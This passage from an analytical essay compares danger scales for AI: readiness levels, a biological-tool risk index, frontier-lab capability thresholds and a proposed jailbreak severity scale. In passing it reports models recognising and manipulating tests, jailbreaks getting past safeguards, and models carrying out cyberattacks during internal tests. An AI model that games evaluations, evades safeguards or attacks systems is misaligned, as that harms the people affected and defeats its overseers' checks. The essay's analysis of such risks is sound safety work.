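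Every programme in the data has a final duration, so the study can't show how often a technology at level 4 never works. Someone weighting AI dangers would want that figure most, because many alarming demonstrations may never lead to a real danger.

The researchers advise giving decision-makers a range of likely delays instead of a single date. They estimate that a plan at level 6 with 30% extra time has an even chance of overrunning, and that 43% extra time reduces the chance to 20%. These estimates assume that delays follow a bell curve, which the researchers had too little data to confirm. A published reply, *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011), discusses their use of probability distributions, among other points. Engineers have built many other models that use TRLs to forecast cost or time, and *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost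 and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) offers a way to classify them by their assumptions.

### Weapon programmes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has long blamed immature technology for late and expensive weapons. In 2007 testimony that Dubos and colleagues quote, GAO said that space programmes that start with technology at level 6 or higher greatly reduce the risk of costly delays, "though not completely". The best programmes it had studied aimed for level 7.

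GAO also relied on case studies. INCOSE (2012), an association of systems engineers, reproduces two examples from a 1999 report: voice-activated controls for a Jaguar car and a new type of periscope for the Virginia-class submarine. Both technologies advanced through the levels until they posed little risk to the product. But examples chosen for their success can't show how many other technologies reached the same levels and still caused problems.

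Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) tested GAO's advice more systematically in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, using data from GAO's yearly assessments. They found enough data on 54 of 128 weapon systems and chose 32 of those at random, eight each from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and joint programmes. They grouped the programmes by the maturity of their technology at the start and fitted curves like the one for spacecraft. Programmes that started with immature technology had longer delays and larger cost increases up to the design review. The curves for delay and cost each accounted for about 99% of the variation.

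A later study did not reproduce the result for cost. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that technology maturity affected only schedule, while design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both schedule and cost. The two analyses may have covered different stages of development, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the different results are a reason to be wary of near-perfect fits, which are easy to get when a curve only has to fit a few group averages.

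For danger weights, the 2015 result suggests using TRLs to estimate when a harmful technique might become usable, but not how much damage it would do. Even the timing estimates need care, because NASA and the Pentagon publish plans and pay teams to move a technology up the scale, whereas nobody knows how many criminals are working on a given attack or how much money they have.

### Arithmetic on levels

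A TRL describes one component, but a system can fail even if every component works on its own. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology therefore added an integration readiness level for each connection between components. They used matrix multiplication to combine the two kinds of level into a System Readiness Level, which several major defence programmes adopted.

In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) calls these operations "meaningless" because both inputs are ordinal, and warns that the result could harm a system's development. In a simplified case, a component at level 8 with a connection at level 3 scores 8 × 3 = 24, and a component at level 5 with a connection at level 5 scores 25. If NASA had numbered its top two levels 9 and 10 instead of 8 and 9, the order of the levels would be the same, but the first component would score 9 × 3 = 27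 and rank above the second.

Some steps between levels are also harder than others. In slides from 2010, Kujawski quotes a Pentagon handbook's warning that TRLs "do not indicate the difficulty in achieving the next TRL level". A laboratory might move quickly from level 3 to level 4 and then need ten years to reach level 5.

Even the spacecraft study averaged levels. Dubos and colleagues weighted each component's level by its cost and rounded the programme's average down, so 4.62 became 4. A spacecraft with 90% of its cost in level 9 parts and 10% in a level 2 part would average 8.3 and count as level 8, although it can't fly until the level 2 part works. The researchers argue that cheap components seldom delay a programme. They considered using the lowest component level instead, but wanted to account for each component's importance.

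When an attack has several necessary steps, the readiness level of the least ready step is the better guide. Similarly, AI platforms in biology often combine a proven component with an experimental one, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues say the least ready component determines the readiness of the whole platform.

### Who assigns the level

Different people can give the same technology different levels. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2025) presents two new versions of the scale, meant to depend less on the rater than NASA's does, and reports a pilot test. Bakke and Haskins surveyed users to find out whether organisations without trained assessors can use TRLs. They call the scale "to some degree mystical" from an engineer's point of view.

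In *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar note that managers have used TRLs to make decisions worth millions of dollars. Through interviews at seven organisations, they found 15 recurring problems with TRLs, which concern system complexity, project planning and review, and the validity of the ratings.

People may misstate a rating when funding or regulation depends on it. If a funder pays only for projects at level 6, an applicant may describe a laboratory as a "relevant environment" to qualify. An AI developer would have the opposite incentive if a higher level brought stricter rules, and might describe a working attack as a mere demonstration. The studies of NASA and weapon programmes took the recorded levels as given and did not measure how often raters misstate them.

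People who defend TRLs often make a more modest claim for them. Ruiz Serra and colleagues say TRLs provide a common language for comparing maturity across fields, and INCOSE (2026) calls them useful for a high-level view of risk but no replacement for a proper engineering review. A funder who hears "level 4" learns that something has worked in a laboratory but not yet outside one, which is useful even if the steps between levels are unequal. But the levels are still ordinal, so their value as a common language doesn't justify multiplying a danger weight by them.

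### Readiness scales for AI

Researchers have adapted the levels to AI several times. In 2021, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality, because a system can be ready for a narrow job but far from ready for a broad one. The network attacker in the example above might be at level 9 for finding well-known flaws but level 3 for breaking into any company it is given. A danger weight based on readiness would therefore depend on how broadly the evaluator defined the skill.

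In 2022 Lavin and colleagues published readiness levels for machine learning. According to Ruiz Serra and colleagues, Lavin's group emphasises that a system is ready only when all its parts are, including the flow of data into it and the equipment that runs it.

Ruiz Serra and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied ordinary TRLs to AI models for biology in 2026. They stress that the ratings are their own judgment and only indicative:

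| AI model or product | What it does | TRL | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomatter's platform | Designs enzymes for industry | 7–8 | Commercial contracts with large companies |
| AlphaFold 2 and 3 | Predict the shapes of proteins | 5–6 | Routine use in research and more than 200 million published structures |
| RFdiffusion and ESM3 | Design new proteins | 4–5 | Many designs work in laboratory tests |
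| OpenCRISPR-1 | An AI-designed gene editor | 2–3 | Works in human cells, but no clinical use |

AlphaFold's rating looks low for a tool that scientists use every day and whose creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It is low because no regulator has formally accepted its predictions as a certified part of an application for a new drug. Ruiz Serra and colleagues call this kind of gap the maturity paradox.

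If the top readiness levels require certification, a harmful use can become practical while the tool's official level stays at 5, because a person making a weapon doesn't need the regulator's approval that a drug company does. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give less weight to immature dangers.

Attackers may also need less reliability than the scale requires. NASA can't send a repair crew to most of its spacecraft, so a technology has to work the first time. A hacker who can keep retrying may be satisfied with a tool that usually fails, even though an engineer might give it a low readiness level.

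Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe two warnings from research on biological AI. In one study, safeguards on the genome model Evo 2 failed, and it generated sequences that closely resembled dangerous human pathogens. In an earlier study, researchers showed that a model for designing new molecules could design highly toxic ones. Both results were computer output, and turning a design into a working weapon would take many more steps. They would rate about level 3 on the TRL scale. They deserve some weight, but the scale doesn't specify how much.

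The evidence for a level can also look weaker later. Ruiz Serra and colleagues put MULTI-evolve, a system for improving proteins, at level 4–5. They add that an outside commentary found its predictions on new data no better than those made by adding up the effects of single mutations.

### The index of biological AI tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, include maturity in the danger ratings of their Global Risk Index. The index covers AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will change. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They rated each of these for capabilities that someone could misuse and for "maturity & availability", then combined the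 ratings into a composite score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. For the other 29, in Zakaria's words, no immediate action was required. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, are open source, so anyone can copy them.

Rating maturity separately from capability is better than making a single judgment of danger, since a reader can see why a tool got its score. Grouping maturity with availability is harder to justify. On a combined scale, an unfinished tool that anyone can download could get a similar rating to a polished one that one company keeps private. The downloadable tool may be the greater worry, because strangers can improve it and, as Zakaria points out, nobody can recall it.

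Outsiders can't easily test the index. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon, the index doesn't name the 57 tools, probably to avoid directing criminals to them. This is sensible, but it means that only the team and people it trusts could later compare the colours with any actual misuse.

The index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study. RAND says existing assessments are mostly static. It is building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically, screen them with a language model and pass the most important ones to experts. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate, which is sensible because developers would be rating themselves.

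### Slow hardware and fast software

NASA built its scale for machines that take years to design, build and launch, but software can develop much faster. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared six months after the original. Many developers also release their own models openly. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that about 58% of these models come with public code for running them, and about 23% with open weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Only 1.4% of specialised biological models have any safeguards.

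A low level therefore gives less reassurance about software than about a satellite. If a danger weight based on a tool's starting level stays in use for a year, and the tool becomes practical after six months, the weight will be too low for the second half of the year. The surge in published software flaws in 2026 is a recent example of how quickly this can happen.

A tool can also become more dangerous without changing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, emphasizes biological tools used by AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Once an agent can run a design program that used to need an expert operator, a novice may be able to use it. The program's own TRL would stay the same, so this is another case of the integration problem.

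Not every technology advances quickly, however. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that experts saw recent progress in biological tools as refinement rather than fundamental change. Large biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. Deliberately causing an epidemic also requires physical work that downloaded tools can't replace. In the laboratory trial that Musheno describes, AI gave no significant help with this kind of work.

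This suggests rating the steps of an attack separately. The slow steps, such as growing a microbe, resemble the hardware that the TRL scale was made for, and a low rating for them may last for years. The software steps need to be re-rated often. Nearly every step of online fraud or hacking is software, so an evaluator has little reason to expect a long delay between a convincing demonstration and real use.

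Del Castello and Willis (2025) take a similar approach in another RAND study, *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent*. They asked experts to rate the current and near-term maturity of eight biotechnologies, then assessed how each would affect the steps that a group without state support must take to create a biological weapon. Rating near-term maturity partly addresses the problem of speed, because it identifies immature technologies that are likely to mature soon. The ratings still depend on which experts are asked, and Del Castello and Willis recommend consulting a broader range of them.

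## Danger levels for whole AI models

Companies that build advanced AI models usually set capability thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed one, rather than adding up weighted scores for separate skills. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the main developers promised to set such thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

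### Anthropic's first safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act by themselves to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined.

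Anthropic copied the practice of tying each level to a set of precautions. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

At first, Anthropic used "ASL" to mean either a class of models or a set of safeguards. Microbiologists rate hazards and safeguards separately, assigning risk groups to microbes and biosafety levels to laboratories. In October 2024 Anthropic moved closer to that system by limiting "ASL" to safeguards and describing dangerous abilities in separate capability thresholds. This let it match safeguards to particular abilities instead of broad classes of models.

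Anthropic writes its own thresholds and judges its own models against them, whereas a laboratory can't decide for itself that Ebola virus belongs in risk group 2, because an outside body assigns the level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the decision. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

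### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company keeps the name ASL-3 for protections it already uses, but it no longer lists the controls that future levels would require, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe.

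WHO gave a similar reason for dropping fixed biosafety levels in 2020. But a laboratory often has to convince a safety committee or an inspector, while Anthropic's own executives approve its argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a risk assessment good.

Anthropic has narrowed its old promise to pause. It now distinguishes between measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. For instance, it would delay a very capable model if it had a clear lead, or if its competitors had all adopted strong safeguards that it had yet to match. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

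The current policy has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A model lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists |
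| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access and enough skill at deception that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |

A "misaligned" system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This threshold depends on exposure as well as hazard, because the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not in a homework app.

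OpenAI uses different levels. The first version of its policy had four levels of risk, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has only two. It defines a High model as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could create entirely new ways. OpenAI may now release a High model, but only with suitable safeguards, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

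The levels apply separately to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It put nuclear and radiological dangers in a group of topics for which it is still developing tests. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

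Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added one for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model's ability to change people's minds can therefore raise its danger level at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

### Thresholds for abilities and thresholds for harm

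Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the three companies' wording on cyberattacks. They used version 3.0 of both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies and version 2 of OpenAI's. In simpler words, the thresholds are:

| Company and level | What would cross the threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
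| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically finds and exploits useful flaws | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Ability |

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could agree on a common minimum. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level.

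OpenAI's definition of High rates hazard, meaning what a model is able to do, while Google DeepMind's definition is closer to rating risk, meaning the harm to be expected from it. Suppose a company has a model that can automate attacks on well-defended networks but lets only twenty trusted security firms use it. The model would meet OpenAI's definition, which doesn't mention who has access. It might not meet Google DeepMind's, because giving access to so few users may add little expected harm.

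Anthropic's later policy still has no cyber threshold. Until February 2026, the policy described a worrying level of cyber ability, but Anthropic said the exact threshold wasn't yet clear. It then removed the category without setting one. Two months later, before the surge in published software flaws, it announced Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding such flaws. Anthropic says the policy covers only the most catastrophic risks and that other rules deal with other harms, so a missing threshold doesn't mean there are no safeguards. But under this policy, no level of cyber ability would by itself trigger stronger ones.

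Two other claims in the comparison need qualifying. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe abilities, but its general definitions of High and Critical describe severe harm, so the abilities stand in for a judgment about harm that OpenAI made beforehand. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold based on how fast AI is progressing and say it covers all three companies' wording. It covers only half of Anthropic's, because a model that could replace the company's whole research staff would cross Anthropic's threshold even if the pace of progress had not doubled.

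The companies and lawmakers also set different thresholds for the worst category. California's law on advanced AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. An evaluator who weighted every "catastrophic" skill equally could be treating 50 deaths the same as several million.

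### Thresholds that are hard to rule out

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and that is becoming harder to tell. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

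When a company can't rule out that a model has reached a danger level, it can apply that level's stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. This rule errs on the side of safety, as the CVSS version 4.0 calculator does with blank ratings. But it can also put a model that has shown a dangerous ability at the same level as one whose testers were unsure.

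A company can also change what a threshold means. Anthropic has clarified its threshold for automated research twice since the rewrite in February 2026. In April it explained that "doubling" refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. If AI normally improves ninefold each year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

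In July, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would be much slower without AI. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace. The pace is then double what it would have been, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that accelerates itself, and admits that it has been hard to define.

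Both clarifications make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic may well have meant this all along, and nothing suggests that it made the clarifications to avoid stricter duties. But a company that defines a threshold, tests its own models and then interprets the definition has the same kind of freedom as the car engineers who could choose how to rate exposure.

### Where the comparison with microbes fails

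A microbe usually has a risk group before a laboratory starts work on it, and the group rarely changes. Developers learn what a model can do only by testing it during or after training, and the result depends on how well they test. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one, or having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly underestimated the models.

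Unlike a microbe, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its August 2026 report on the risks of its models lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

A model's danger level also depends on the tools around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews research on software that lets a model plan a task, run other programs and act on the results. Such software can make a model more capable, and can sometimes lead it to give help it would otherwise refuse. In one set of tests on DNA design, laboratory automation and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, every AI agent did better than the median human expert.

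A danger level based only on the original model can miss abilities that other people add after its release. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Researchers later trained it on 110 harmful human viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

Uplift also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show how much uplift has grown.

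A lone attacker may gain information but still lack laboratory skills, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it already has experts, but a small improvement there could matter more. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user. A single level for a model can't show these differences unless it also states which kind of user it applies to, as Anthropic's two weapons thresholds do.

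Chan and colleagues still support thresholds, and want each one to impose duties in proportion to the danger. They offer their tiers for biological AI as a heuristic for coordination, not a validated score. They also distinguish several achievements that people may confuse: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a gene or a whole genome, building a living organism, and building a dangerous one. A model that generates a new genome has not necessarily designed a dangerous microbe, which would also need traits such as the ability to spread. Even without numbers, these distinctions help evaluators identify which claim a test result supports.

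### One level for an uneven set of abilities

Microbes can be dangerous in several ways, but a general AI model has a much wider range of abilities. A model may be excellent at hacking and poor at laboratory work, and a single danger level has to summarise both.

OpenAI's scheme shows how much information a single level would lose. A model can be below High, at High or at Critical in each of three areas, so there are 27 possible profiles. If OpenAI published only a model's highest level, one profile would count as below High, seven as High and 19 as Critical. A model that was Critical in cybersecurity and below High in the other two areas would get the same level as one that was Critical in all three, though they would need different safeguards.

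OpenAI avoids this by giving a separate level for each area. Anthropic, which made whole-model levels famous, has moved in the same direction and now mostly works with a list of separate thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

Separate levels for each area still hide differences within a level, since a model that has barely reached High in cybersecurity gets the same level as one just short of Critical. Ratings of the remaining risk can also be vague. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separately assesses the risk from several ways its models could cause harm. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating for models that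 tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. It is good that incidents can change a rating, but these words don't show whether the risk had grown by 10% or tenfold.

### The case for levels

The main advantage of a level is that it can be tied to specific actions. If a model's weighted total D rises from 500 to 5,000, the increase doesn't show which safeguards to add. If a model could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, Anthropic's policy calls for filters against dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass them, and protection against theft of the model.

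Levels also give testers a specific claim to check. OpenAI tested whether Astra might have Critical cyber ability, and told the public within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic says its earlier policy put useful pressure on its staff to get safeguards ready. GovAI says such policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

These advantages depend on deciding the response beforehand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. A level without a planned response may still serve as a warning, but people won't know from it what to do next.

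### A proposed government scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an anonymous proposal from November 2026, would have the United States government define AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice. The White House had prepared its own framework for evaluating AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it.

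The proposal would create the outside body that Anthropic's scheme lacks. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to the models, and check whether the safeguards matched each model's danger level. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

Two precedents for AI hazard levels are biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The Department assigns its categories largely by comparing the measured amount of each radioactive material on site with set limits, while biosafety levels start from expert judgment. AI hazard levels would be more like biosafety levels, because no one has found a quantity that represents a model's danger as well as the amount of plutonium in a store represents the store's danger.

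Six months is also a short time for the agencies to invent the AI levels. NIH planned to take about a year just to overhaul biosafety rules it had used for decades. The proposal doesn't settle whether a model would get one level or a separate level for each kind of danger.

The most promising part of the proposal is the commitment to test the levels against real incidents, which the designers of the older systems seldom made at the start. The proposal doesn't explain how the test would work. Incidents such as the cyberattacks by Anthropic's models could show whether the lower levels are in a sensible order, but they provide little evidence about the highest levels, which concern catastrophes that haven't happened. The agencies would also need to set some incidents aside while they write the levels, to avoid the circular testing that weakened the SpillOver ranking.

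## CVSS-style scores for AI systems

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards against giving dangerous help. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A company that keeps receiving reports of jailbreaks therefore has to decide which to fix first, much as security teams use CVSS to prioritize software flaws. Several groups are now adapting CVSS to AI. Unlike capability thresholds, which apply to a whole model, these scores rate a single weakness.

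### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

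Anthropic then tested other models. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic is right, all its users lost access for nearly three weeks because of an overstated danger.

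The comparison isn't conclusive. A weaker model may spot a flaw when given the right piece of code but miss it when searching a whole program, and Anthropic doesn't describe how much guidance it gave the other models. Anthropic and the government also had no shared scale for comparing their judgments.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

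| Axis | What the rater judges | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further than they already go | 4: expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | 0: a single software flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
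| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate level of discoverability for techniques that professional testers can find with standard effort.

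Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that yields expert attack code only after days of careful prompting would therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few results that work.

The rater adds up the four scores, and the sum determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. In its examples, as reported by Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

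Two rules can override the sum. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. In all other cases, raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is very dangerous, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak could be combined with another known one to do much more damage.

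Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether attackers are using the technique, even though CISA bases many of its urgent deadlines on known attacks.

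### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. It imagines three cases in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw at different times. In two of them, the model finds it in December 2021, when no other tool can, and the jailbreak counts as severe.

In the third case, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. It would get CJS-0 even if the technique were public and worked on the first try. The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, and only the baseline (what attackers can already do without the jailbreak) changes.

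CVSS does nearly the opposite. Its base score doesn't fall when scanners become able to detect a flaw, and its optional threat ratings rise when attack code becomes available. The difference makes sense because the two systems have different purposes. The owner of a flawed server wants to know how exposed it is, and widely available attack tools increase that exposure. CJS rates how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

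A moving baseline therefore measures uplift. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, fixing a jailbreak prevents little harm and may hinder people who use the model to repair software. Anthropic also uses this baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers searches for flaws that other models can find low-risk, and expects to allow many of them. When competitors catch up, the same request can move from high-risk to low-risk.

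One drawback is that scores from different dates aren't comparable. Suppose jailbreaks of a company's models mostly rate CJS-3 in one year and CJS-1 in the next. The company's safeguards may have improved, or other tools may have caught up with its models. Readers could tell these apart more easily if each score were published with its date and the list of tools used for comparison, much as FIRST requires CVSS scores to be published with the ratings behind them.

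The scale also gives no weight to danger that all models share. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each makes attackers 20% more successful than the best tool before it. A jailbreak of any one of them would bring only a small capability gain. But after all ten releases, attackers would be about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as successful as at the start.

A single release can also raise the baseline sharply. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software exploits by itself. In the report's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but an American government testing centre also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

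After that release, a jailbreak of a Claude model that gave attackers only the same help would probably score low on capability gain, even though attackers as a whole had become more dangerous. So one company's weak safeguards can make jailbreaks of its competitors' models appear less severe.

*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the security group 0din, describes another scoring system inspired by CVSS. It includes a technique's "blast radius" across models, so a technique that works on every company's models is treated as an industry-wide problem. The CJS result depends heavily on whether the rater compares the jailbroken model with models whose safeguards are working or with other jailbroken models. In the second case, a technique that works everywhere could show almost no capability gain.

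The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already described the choice of baseline (the "baselining challenge") as an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach.

### Whether adding the four scores makes sense

Critics of CVSS object to arithmetic on ordinal ratings, and CJS adds up ratings too. But the sum would be sound if each axis were logarithmic, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them:

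log a + log b = log (a × b)

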